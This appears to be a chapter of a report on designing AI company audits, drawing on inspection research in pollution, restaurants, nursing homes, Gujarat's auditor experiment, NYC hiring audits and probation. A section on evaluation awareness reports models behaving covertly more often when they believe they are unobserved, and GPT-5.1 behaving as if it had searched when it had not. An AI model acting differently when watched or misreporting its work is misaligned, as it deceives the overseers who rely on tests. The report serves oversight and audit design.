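The timing of an inspection, and whether to give notice, matter much only if people change their behaviour around inspections. The best evidence on whether they do comes from settings outside AI where researchers could observe what happened when no inspector was present.

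Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied US air pollution monitors that run only one day in six, on dates the Environmental Protection Agency publishes a year ahead. Using satellite data from 2001 to 2013, Zou found 1.6% less particle pollution around these monitors on the days they ran than on other days. The gap was over 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and almost zero after a period of clean air. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, and it disappeared where a one-in-six monitor had been retired.

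Zou's results suggest that some polluters cut back briefly on monitored days, possibly with help from local governments. On days when the monitors ran, cities were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less. Local officials had a reason to time warnings this way, because counties, not individual factories, face the penalties for breaking the limit. The agency accepted partial monitoring because running a monitor every day cost about $41,000 a year instead of $21,000, according to its 1993 figures.

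Even a few hours' warning can change what inspectors find. In Las Vegas, inspectors often check several restaurants in one casino or shopping mall during the same visit, so every restaurant after the first can guess that an inspection is coming. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, compared the same restaurants' results when inspected first and when inspected later, using a main sample of 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants. Inspectors gave restaurants 21% more penalty points when inspecting them first, and cited 31% more critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning. The difference was mostly in violations that staff could fix quickly.

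The same could easily happen at an AI company. If an auditor interviews five research teams over a week, the last team will know on Monday what the auditor is asking about. Makofske suggests that inspectors could visit a building as a group, and auditors could likewise question several teams at once.

Inspections can be predictable even when nobody announces them. US nursing homes must have an unannounced inspection at least every 15 months, but 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) uses daily staffing records and patient assessments to show that homes make less effort after an inspection, when another is unlikely, and more as the next one approaches. Patients are also more likely to die in the low-effort periods, and the study found no sign that differences in the homes' patients at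 those times explained this.

They then built a model to estimate the effects of other schedules. They estimate that the threat of inspection currently saves 886 lives a year, and that making the timing unpredictable, with the same number of inspections, would save about 10% more, as much as carrying out 10% more inspections. Effort rises quickly when the risk of inspection goes from very low to moderate, but more slowly after that. A steady moderate risk therefore produces more effort overall than the current pattern, in which the risk starts near zero and rises sharply only after about eight months.

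The drawback is that some homes would go longer without an inspection, so regulators would have 2.7% less information about them in an average week. That loss seems small, but it could be larger at AI companies, where conditions change faster than in a nursing home. The estimate of lives saved also comes from a model, since no regulator has tried the change.

### Temporary effort and lasting improvement

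An auditor who visits once cannot tell whether a better result on inspection day means that the organisation has improved or only that people tried harder while someone was watching.

US hospitals receive unannounced visits from the Joint Commission, an accreditation body. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during those visits with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. Within 30 days, 7.03% of patients admitted during a visit had died, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjusting for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death fewer for every 830 patients. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The adjusted gap in major teaching hospitals was 0.38 points.

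Hospital mortality fell during the inspections and rose again after the inspectors left. The researchers found no significant change in the infection and patient safety measures they examined. *Under Scrutiny*, Miller's Harvard Medical School account of the study, reports their view that staff may have been more vigilant during the visits. If so, the visits helped patients, but an auditor who measured quality during them would have overestimated how safe the hospitals usually were.

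Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, describe a more deliberate response in nursing homes. During an inspection, homes brought in more nurses, admitted fewer new patients and temporarily discharged more of their current patients. Most of these changes disappeared the day after the inspection ended.

The inspections still helped to show which homes were better than others, even though ratings based on them probably made every home look better than it was. Chen and Dillender estimate that staying in a home with an above-median rating lowered a patient's risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points. An AI audit might likewise rank companies fairly well even if all of them had prepared for it, but it would be less useful for deciding whether any of them was safe enough.

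When inspectors cited a home for a specific failing, some types of citation led to improvements in care that lasted into later quarters. Citations with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had little effect. An auditor of AI systems who wants lasting change should therefore give the company a precise finding, such as "reviewers closed 40 of 200 alerts without opening the log", and a deadline. The auditor can then check alerts from a later month without having told the company that they would be examined.

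Workplace safety inspections are another encouraging example, because the estimated fall in injuries lasted for years. Many workplace hazards are physical, and a guard fitted to a machine is likely to stay after the inspector leaves. By the same reasoning, a technical change, such as blocking a test environment's internet access, should last longer than a promise to review alerts more carefully.

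### When announcing an inspection works better

Giving notice is sometimes better than surprise. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares setting exams with deterring speeding drivers. He argues that incentives should be concentrated when people find it hard to do what the rule asks. For students who find learning hard, that means telling them exactly what the test will cover.

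Announcing inspections in advance can produce more compliance than random inspections. Suppose an AI company has ten contractors and an auditor can inspect two of them each month. A contractor that skips a required safety check saves $30,000 but pays a $100,000 penalty if caught. If inspections are random and unannounced, each contractor has a 20% chance of being caught. The expected penalty is $20,000, which is less than the saving, so all ten skip the check. If the auditor announces which two contractors will be inspected, those two comply because they would certainly be penalized otherwise. The other eight know they won't be inspected and still skip the check.

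If skipping the check saved only $10,000, the result would be reversed. The expected penalty of $20,000 under random inspection would make all ten comply, while announcing the inspections would again make only two comply. Surprise inspections work best when rules are cheap to follow or penalties are high. The auditor may do better to announce inspections when a rule is costly to follow and the penalty is weak.

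The auditor could also draw the two contractors at random each month before announcing them. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that bursts of intense enforcement at random times can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime.

The best timing also depends on the kind of work being inspected. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, by Ball and Knoepfle, models a manager who can only find out whether someone is working by paying for an inspection. Random inspections are best when the work mainly prevents breakdowns, and predictable ones are best when it mainly produces breakthroughs. On this view, an auditor should make unannounced visits to the team that keeps an AI company's monitors running, but agree review dates with the team trying to invent a better monitor.

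Giving notice also has practical advantages. It allows time to arrange what an auditor may need, such as accounts on secure systems, permission from customers and a room where sensitive material can be read. It also helps ensure that key staff are available, such as the only engineer who understands a safety filter. If a company fixes a fault because an audit is coming, its users benefit immediately, but the audit will underestimate how common such faults were.

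Each year, Minneapolis carries out an announced inspection and then an unannounced one at about 1,000 restaurants that handle food in riskier ways. The programme, which began in 2002 and is described in *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program*, is meant to give operators the information and tools they need to manage food safety themselves. An AI auditor could use an announced visit to arrange access and explain the standard, and a later surprise check to see whether any improvements had lasted.

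When auditors inspect records, they can often give notice without losing the benefits of surprise. If an auditor announces a visit on 1 June and then samples conversations and agent logs from March to May, the company can prepare its staff but can't change what its systems did in those months. This works only if the company keeps its logs long enough and cannot edit or delete them once it knows about the audit. Surprise is most valuable where records don't help, such as for checking settings that leave none or seeing how staff respond to a live alert. An embedded evaluator who already has an account and a desk can check these without warning.

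### When the system itself recognises a test

A system that can detect a test can behave differently during it, even if the test is unannounced. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that could detect laboratory emissions tests. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running, and turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected a test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

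Testing the cars more often, or on random dates, would have made no difference, because the software responded to the conditions of the test, not its date. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by putting portable equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The European Union later added road tests to its approval process for new cars.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, but a language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Test questions are often tidier than real requests, and they may involve invented companies or a suspiciously convenient temptation to misbehave.

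The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Joe Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. This method does not show whether a model thinks about tests when nobody asks.

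Another approach is to count how often a model says, unprompted, that it may be being tested. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report Anthropic published with the model in September 2025, found that the model did this in about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, says that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much of this in early testing that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

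Counts of how often a model mentions being tested are best read as minimums for how often it notices a test. A model may react to signs of a test without writing about them, and a company could lower the count by training a model not to mention tests it still recognises. A low count in a system card is therefore weak evidence that the test results reflect the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

The most informative experiments change whether a model seems to believe it is being tested, and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that special training had cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in tests from 13% to 0.4%. The training also made the model more likely to mention being tested. When the researchers altered its written reasoning, covert behaviour became less likely if the model believed it was being tested and more likely if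 it believed it wasn't. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests. When Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being tested, bad behaviour increased somewhat.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 80% of tests and 20% of ordinary tasks. It causes harm in 0.1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 1% when it does not. Testers would then measure a harm rate of 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%. In ordinary use the rate would be 0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 1% = 0.82%, about three times as high. The published measurements are not enough to do this calculation for a real product, because they seldom cover how often a model mistakes real work for a test or how its behaviour changes when it does.

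Evaluation awareness can also make a system look less safe than it is, because a model that believes nothing is real may be less careful. In one of the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude Mythos 5's reasoning treated a real organisation's systems as part of a simulation.

### Tests built from real use

Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real user conversations. They remove personal details and the last reply, have the new model write that reply instead, and ask reviewers or another model to grade it. Users never see the new reply, so testers can try out a model before its release without putting users at risk.

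OpenAI described tests of this kind in late 2025, using ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. It reported that its models seldom recognised them as tests. The method also revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information, a problem nobody had set out to find. Testers writing scenarios from scratch would probably not have thought of it.

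An outside auditor could use the same method with a random sample of conversations to estimate how often the new model's replies are harmful across the sampled traffic. All the limits on rare harms described earlier would apply to the estimate.

The method works less well for long conversations and for agents. In a long conversation, everything before the last reply came from an older model, and the user might have responded differently to the new one. If an agent's task involves sending email or changing files, the tester has to build a copy of the email or file system, and flaws in the copy may reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Past conversations also can't show how people will use a tool that doesn't exist yet.

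Real conversations also come only from settings where the company keeps the text and may use it for this purpose, so they exclude customers whose data the company doesn't retain and people who have opted out. An auditor who wants to test a model for a hospital's private cloud would need the hospital to supply the cases, or to run the test on its own computers and share only the grades.

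## What documents prepared for auditors leave out

If a hospital runs a test on its own computers and sends the auditor only the scores, the auditor has to trust the hospital. Much audit evidence requires the same trust, because the people being audited wrote or chose it. How far the auditor should believe it depends on who controlled its content and which harms it would miss even if everyone were honest.

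### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a company tells an auditor that its staff review every serious alert about its AI agents within 30 minutes. The auditor could look for support in four places:

| Evidence | Example | Who controls the content | Harm that leaves no trace in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | The written rule about 30 minutes | Managers and lawyers | Anything that happens because staff ignore the rule |
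| Self-reports | The incident register, or staff's answers to the auditor's questions | The people reporting, who may be responsible for the problem | Harm that nobody noticed or wanted to report |
| Automatic logs | The time at which someone opened each alert | The engineers who decide what to record and how long to keep it | Harm on systems without logging, or after a conversation ends |
| Evidence the auditor collects | A test alert that the auditor sets off | The auditor, within the access the company allows | Harm that is rare, or that stops during the visit |

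An auditor who reads only a company's policies learns what should happen, not what does. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a US credit bureau that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had a documented list of its risks and policies for handling incidents, but it failed to patch known weaknesses in its systems, and attackers exploited them.

Self-reports describe real events, but only those that somebody notices and is willing to report. Hospital incident reports miss many injuries to patients for this reason, and in audits of sexual abuse in prisons, victims may also fear retaliation.

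A company's answers to an auditor are also self-reports. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. This approach protects secrets, but an honest answer can still be wrong. Before July 2026, for example, Anthropic would have told any auditor that certain test environments had no internet connection, because it mistakenly believed this.

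Automatic logs are harder to slant, since software writes them whether or not an audit is coming. But a chat log ends with the chat, so if a user takes a dangerous dose an hour later, the log may look like any other conversation about medicine.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how far audit reports can depart from the facts comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to be technically qualified and recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

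Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system with four parts:

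- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

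The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare audit reports with actual pollution under both systems.

The table shows the share of readings for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings | Re-measurements |
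|---|---|---|
| The plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Where plants chose their auditors, the auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the particulate limit, while re-measurements put 59% over it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the re-measurements did not, as they would have if plants were cleaning up only as much as the law requires.

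Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported fewer readings within the limits at plants under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from honest firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings are genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

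The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from a truthful report, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties on plants slightly over a limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time. Better audits would probably have reduced pollution less if the regulator had ignored them.

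The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But the readings that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They also warn that the effect might fade over time, for example if the people re-measuring began to collude with the auditors. Under the new system, about 30% of plants still submitted no reports each year.

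AI audits mostly resemble the old system. Under the Illinois act, for example, the developer still hires and pays the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord doesn't define who may carry out assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a company that sells such assessments, so she has a stake in the rules, but the results from Gujarat support her concern.

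Assigning auditors at random would be harder for frontier AI, where there are few companies and few qualified auditors. An auditor may also need months to learn one company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in markets like this. Re-measurement would be easier to copy, since a regulator could have a second team re-read a random 20% of the records an auditor had judged. But this might not be enough by itself, because as long as companies choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency will still attract business.

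### What New York's hiring audits revealed

The audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires produce one main figure for each group of job applicants:

impact ratio = share of the group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most-selected group that it selects

For tools that score applicants, the calculation uses the share scoring above the median. US regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

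For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for audit reports from 391 employers in late 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because in practice employers judge for themselves whether a tool "substantially assists" their decisions, and so whether the law applies. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that gave the score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study uses the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is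 breaking the law or exempt from it.

The reports that employers did publish were favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer might well decide that hiding a bad result is safer, since the city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day and a federal discrimination case can cost far more.

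Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Bad results were more common in this larger set, where 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. So some employers did publish unfavourable figures. But the audits also left out a great deal:

- **Applicants of unknown race or sex.** In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, whom the auditor then left out of the ratios.
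- **The employer's own results.** The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.
- **Real applicants.** About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function.
- **Earlier results.** Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, replacing it. Of 25 reports from 2023, Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13.

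Applicants with missing demographic data can change an audit's result substantially. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, it selected 90 of 300 women, or 30%, and the ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of applicants with missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8 in the worst case. If those applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure would be 28%.

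The city's enforcement had similar gaps. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not followed its own written procedure for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

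The department relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff also tested whether complaints reached it. They called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls were misrouted. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. A low number of complaints was therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

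Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells Local Law 144 audits, report that the 32 companies reviewed came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. Even a perfect review of those companies would have missed every employer that wrongly decided it was exempt.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Those two changes were probably the most likely to show whether non-compliance was widespread. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

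### A certificate three weeks before a fire

In August 2012, the Italian company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. RINA relied on a local partner for the inspection. About three weeks after the certification, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers. Many could not escape because the windows were barred and the exits were locked.

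A Pakistani court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire. No inspector could have foreseen the arson, but a basic purpose of a safety inspection is to find locked exits, which are deadly however a fire starts. A fire-drill record or a photograph of an open door would not have revealed the locked exits. An inspector would have had to try the doors during an ordinary shift, or talk to workers away from their managers.

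One disaster isn't enough to estimate how often certified factories are unsafe, but it does suggest that auditors should physically test any safeguard on which lives depend, even if a recent certificate covers it. At an AI company, an auditor could try to reach the internet from inside a sealed test environment.

### What documents are good for

Documents are still worth reading. Gomez and colleagues rate governance reviews as the least expensive and least disruptive kind of audit, because they rely mostly on documents, interviews and staff walkthroughs of a process. Findings from these reviews also stay valid for longer than findings about a model or its safety filters.

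Records also let an auditor reconstruct events that seemed unimportant at the time. In August, Anthropic could identify its January 2026 incident only because it had kept the transcripts. OpenAI's account of its June alert is useful because it includes what the on-call staff advised, which a network traffic log would not have shown.

Documents also assign responsibility. If a policy names the person who must stop a dangerous test, the auditor can ask that person why the test continued. Without a named person, everyone involved can say it was somebody else's job. A company with no written rule for stopping a test probably doesn't stop tests consistently.

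Even poor documents can be useful if outsiders can check them. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems because the employers had published something to examine. *Null Compliance* also credits the law with making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City.

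### Testing documents against practice

Financial auditors compare records with events in both directions, and AI auditors can do the same. To check whether the company's reports are accurate, the auditor picks incidents from its register and finds the original logs for each. To check whether the reports are complete, the auditor picks alerts from the original logs and follows each one to see whether it reached a reviewer, the register and, if it was serious, the board.

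The forward test is how an auditor finds what a report leaves out. If an auditor follows 60 randomly chosen serious alerts and 12 never reach the register, the best estimate is that the register omits 20% of serious alerts, with a 95% range of roughly 12% to 32%. The auditor can also see where the 12 stopped. If most stopped with one team, the problem may be easy to fix.

Auditors who start from alerts will still miss events that didn't trigger one, so they should also start from evidence outside the company. They could take a customer's complaint, or a security report from another firm, and look for the same event in the company's records. They can also create an event themselves, as the Comptroller's staff did with their calls to 311. At an AI company, they could send a harmless test message that should set off an alert, and arrange it with one senior manager so that the people who handle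 alerts don't know about the test.

Another test is to repeat a check independently and compare the results. The re-measurements in Gujarat did this, as did the Comptroller's second look at the 32 companies. If all 17 potential problems from that second look were real, the city had found at most 6% of them. At an AI company, the auditor could take 200 conversations that the company's reviewers had judged harmless and give them to new reviewers who don't know the original verdicts. A disagreement doesn't prove the company was wrong, so a third person should settle it.

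Auditors can't repeat everything, and the Gujarat results suggest where to begin. If an auditor found that OpenAI's staff had closed most alerts in the 28th or 29th minute, just before the company's 30-minute rule would have had them pause the activity, the auditor could start by re-examining those alerts.

Some checks must be repeated quickly, because a later repeat would test something different. In Gujarat, the typical re-measurement came ten days after the auditor's visit. An auditor repeating a check on an AI system should use the same model version and settings, and run each test several times because the model's answers vary.

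Auditors should also ask for logs that the company did not select. A company that offers 50 examples of how it handles alerts will choose good ones, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. After the company has stored the logs, the auditor can pick several hours at random and ask for everything from those hours, including failed and abandoned runs. Company staff may have to run the search, but the auditor should write it or at least watch, because a filter that drops "test" accounts could remove the records that matter most.

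Next, the auditor needs to confirm that the logs are complete. The auditor can compare totals with usage or billing data and, if the system numbers its records in order, look for gaps. A gap may have an ordinary cause, such as a server failure, but the auditor should find the cause before relying on the other records.

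## How criminal justice supervision compares

Probation and parole officers have to judge a person's behavior over a whole month from a few short checks. In the United States, a person on probation serves a sentence in the community instead of in prison, and a person on parole has left prison early. Both can be sent to prison for breaking conditions such as staying off drugs. Officers have little time for each case. Hawken and Kleiman (2009) found in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* that officers in one Honolulu unit for high-risk probationers had an average of 87 clients each.

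Criminal justice supervision is a useful comparison for AI auditors mainly because researchers have tested several kinds of it in randomised trials. The evidence on prison inspection and police cameras is weaker, but it includes some well-documented failures.

### Visits, contacts, trackers and cameras

At a scheduled office visit, the officer sees how someone looks and talks for perhaps 20 minutes. For the rest of the month, the officer relies mainly on the person's own account. An AI auditor who interviews a company's safety staff is in much the same position.

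A home visit lets the officer see where the person lives, and an unannounced visit is more likely to show the home as it normally is. But the officer sees only the rooms he or she enters. Relatives, neighbours and employers can describe many more hours of the person's week, although relatives may hold things back out of loyalty or fear, and an employer knows little about what the person does at weekends.

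All of these checks failed in the case of Phillip Garrido, a convicted sex offender who held a kidnapped girl in a hidden part of his backyard in California from 1991 to 2009. He was on federal and then state parole the whole time. State agents visited the house and eventually tracked him by GPS. California's Inspector General reported in 2009 that the agents had not talked to the neighbours or investigated the utility wires visibly running from the house towards the hidden compound. On one visit, an agent met a girl of about 12 and did not investigate who she was. Like the inspectors at Tuwaitha in Iraq, the agents knew the site well but had not looked in the right part of it.

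A GPS ankle monitor records its wearer's location all day, so the wearer gains nothing from knowing when an officer will visit. It doesn't record what the wearer is doing, and it helps only if somebody responds to its alerts. William Bales and colleagues estimated in 2010 that electronic monitoring in Florida cut the risk of failing under supervision by 31%, although the monitors were not randomly assigned. The closest equivalent in AI auditing is a network log, which can show that an agent reached an outside server but not what it was trying to do.

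Police body cameras record more footage than supervisors can watch. If 1,000 officers each work 200 shifts a year and record two hours a shift, they produce 400,000 hours of footage a year. Supervisors therefore tend to watch footage after a complaint or a use of force, and some departments add a random sample. The rest may stay unwatched until the department deletes it.

The officer usually decides when to start recording, which is a more basic weakness. In 2017, a Baltimore officer's body camera showed him finding a bag of drugs in a rubbish-strewn lot. The camera had also automatically saved the 30 seconds before he pressed the button, and a public defender noticed that they showed him putting the bag there. An auditor who relies on an AI agent's logs should likewise find out what starts and stops the recording.

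A randomised trial with more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, DC, found no detectable effect of body cameras on the use of force or on complaints. The trial tested wearing a camera, not reviewing the footage, and there is little good evidence on how often reviewers catch misconduct. But the result suggests that companies shouldn't expect logging alone to make their staff more careful.

### What one drug test a month can catch

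Drug testing is the easiest of these methods to analyse, because a drug leaves a trace for a limited time. The time ranges from about a day to several weeks, depending on the drug and how heavily someone uses it. Suppose it is three days, and an officer tests on one randomly chosen day in every 30. The chance of catching a single use is the share of days on which a test would be positive:

3 ÷ 30 = 0.10, or 10%

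If the person knows the test date, they can stop using drugs three days before it and start again afterwards, which lets them use on 27 days out of 30 and always pass. The table also covers six random tests a month, and four uses spaced far enough apart that their traces don't overlap.

| Tests in 30 days | Chance of catching a single use | Chance of catching at least one of four separate uses |
|---|---|---|
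| One, on a known date that the person avoids | 0% | 0% |
| One, on a random day | 10% | 40% |
| Six, on different random days | 50% | 97% |

One random test a month is therefore poor at catching an isolated lapse but fairly good at catching a habit. Three monthly tests have a 78% chance of catching someone who uses the drug four times a month. The same is true of an auditor who samples a few of an AI agent's runs each month.

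A few hours' notice makes little difference to a drug test. In Hawaii's HOPE programme, described below, participants called a hotline in the morning, and those whose assigned colour came up had to give a sample before 2 pm, too soon to clear a trace that lasts three days. Notice undermines a check only if it is longer than the evidence lasts. An auditor can therefore safely announce a review of stored logs, but not a check on a test environment's internet connection, which engineers can cut in minutes.

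Even a random schedule can have gaps that people learn. Bulman's *Hawaii HOPE* describes a hotline that participants called each weekday morning. If tests never fall on weekends, someone who takes a drug on Friday evening that stays detectable for three days faces only one possible test day, Monday, instead of three. An AI auditor who samples only activity from working hours would leave the same kind of gap, because agents often run overnight.

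### Closer supervision finds more violations

More frequent checks should catch more violations, which would raise the number recorded, but they may also deter people from breaking the rules, which would lower it. This makes the results of supervision hard to interpret.

The largest early test of intensive supervision ran from 1986 to 1991 in 14 programmes across nine US states. Researchers randomly assigned about 2,000 people to intensive supervision or a comparison group (Petersilia and Turner, 1993, *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole*). The table gives averages for the first year. A technical violation is a breach of a supervision condition, such as a curfew, and need not be a crime.

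| Measure | Intensive supervision | Routine supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face meetings per month | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Drug tests per month | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| People with a technical violation | 65% | 38% |
| People with a new arrest | 37% | 33% |
| People returned to prison | 24% | 15% |

The averages aren't fully comparable, because the left column covers all 14 programmes and the right column covers only the eight where the comparison group was on routine supervision. In Atlanta and Macon, for example, officers met the comparison group slightly more often than the intensive group. Houston alone gives a cleaner comparison. There, 81% of people under intensive parole had a technical violation, compared with 33% under routine parole. New arrests differed less, at 44% for the intensive group and 40% for the routine group. Officials sent 21% of the intensive group back to prison for technical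 violations, compared with 4% of the routine group.

CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates programmes, counts the rise in Houston's recorded violations as a negative effect. That is reasonable if the aim was to make people follow the rules, but the rise could also mean that officers had become better at detecting violations. The number recorded is roughly the number committed multiplied by the chance of detection. If closer supervision cut violations by 20% and raised the chance of detection by 30%, the recorded number would still rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

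Petersilia and Turner make this point about arrests too, since closely watched people may be more likely to get caught for the same crimes. In interviews at one California site, people under intensive supervision thought officers were more likely to catch them, especially for drugs. So the trial can't rule out that intensive supervision prevented some crime, but it does show that the programmes didn't deliver the reduction in recorded arrests that many of their supporters had promised.

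It's also unclear how much the extra violations mattered. At the California and Texas sites, the researchers found few significant links between a person's technical violations and new arrests. A programme that returns people to prison for missed curfews may be punishing them for something that does little to predict whether they will commit a crime. The 12 programmes that added supervision also cost more, at about $7,200 per person for a year of supervision and custody, compared with $4,700 for routine supervision.

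AI companies that monitor their systems more closely will have the same problem. OpenAI is extending its monitoring to training runs and evaluations, so it will probably record more incidents even if its models' behaviour doesn't change. A regulator who ranked companies by the number of incidents they report would penalise the one that monitors most closely. Auditors should report how many runs a company monitored alongside the number of incidents it found. To see whether behaviour has changed, they also need at least one check that stays the same, such as judging 5,000 random runs each quarter by the same standard.

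Low-risk probationers may need less supervision than they usually get. From 2007 to 2008, researchers in Philadelphia used a statistical forecast to pick 1,559 people unlikely to commit a serious crime, and randomly assigned some to fewer office visits. Those people had 2.4 visits a year instead of 4.5. According to CrimeSolutions, the trial found no statistically significant difference in reoffending, time to a new arrest or return to custody. *The effects of low-intensity supervision for lower-risk probationers* (Barnes, Hyatt, Ahlman and colleagues, 2012) concludes that agencies with a reliable forecast can safely move resources to people at higher risk.

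That seems right for ordinary reoffending, but a trial of this size could easily miss a small rise in very serious crimes, because few low-risk people commit them whatever their level of supervision. The trial also cut only about two visits a year. An AI auditor could use the result to justify reading fewer records from low-risk settings, but not to stop reading them, since the forecast still needs checking.

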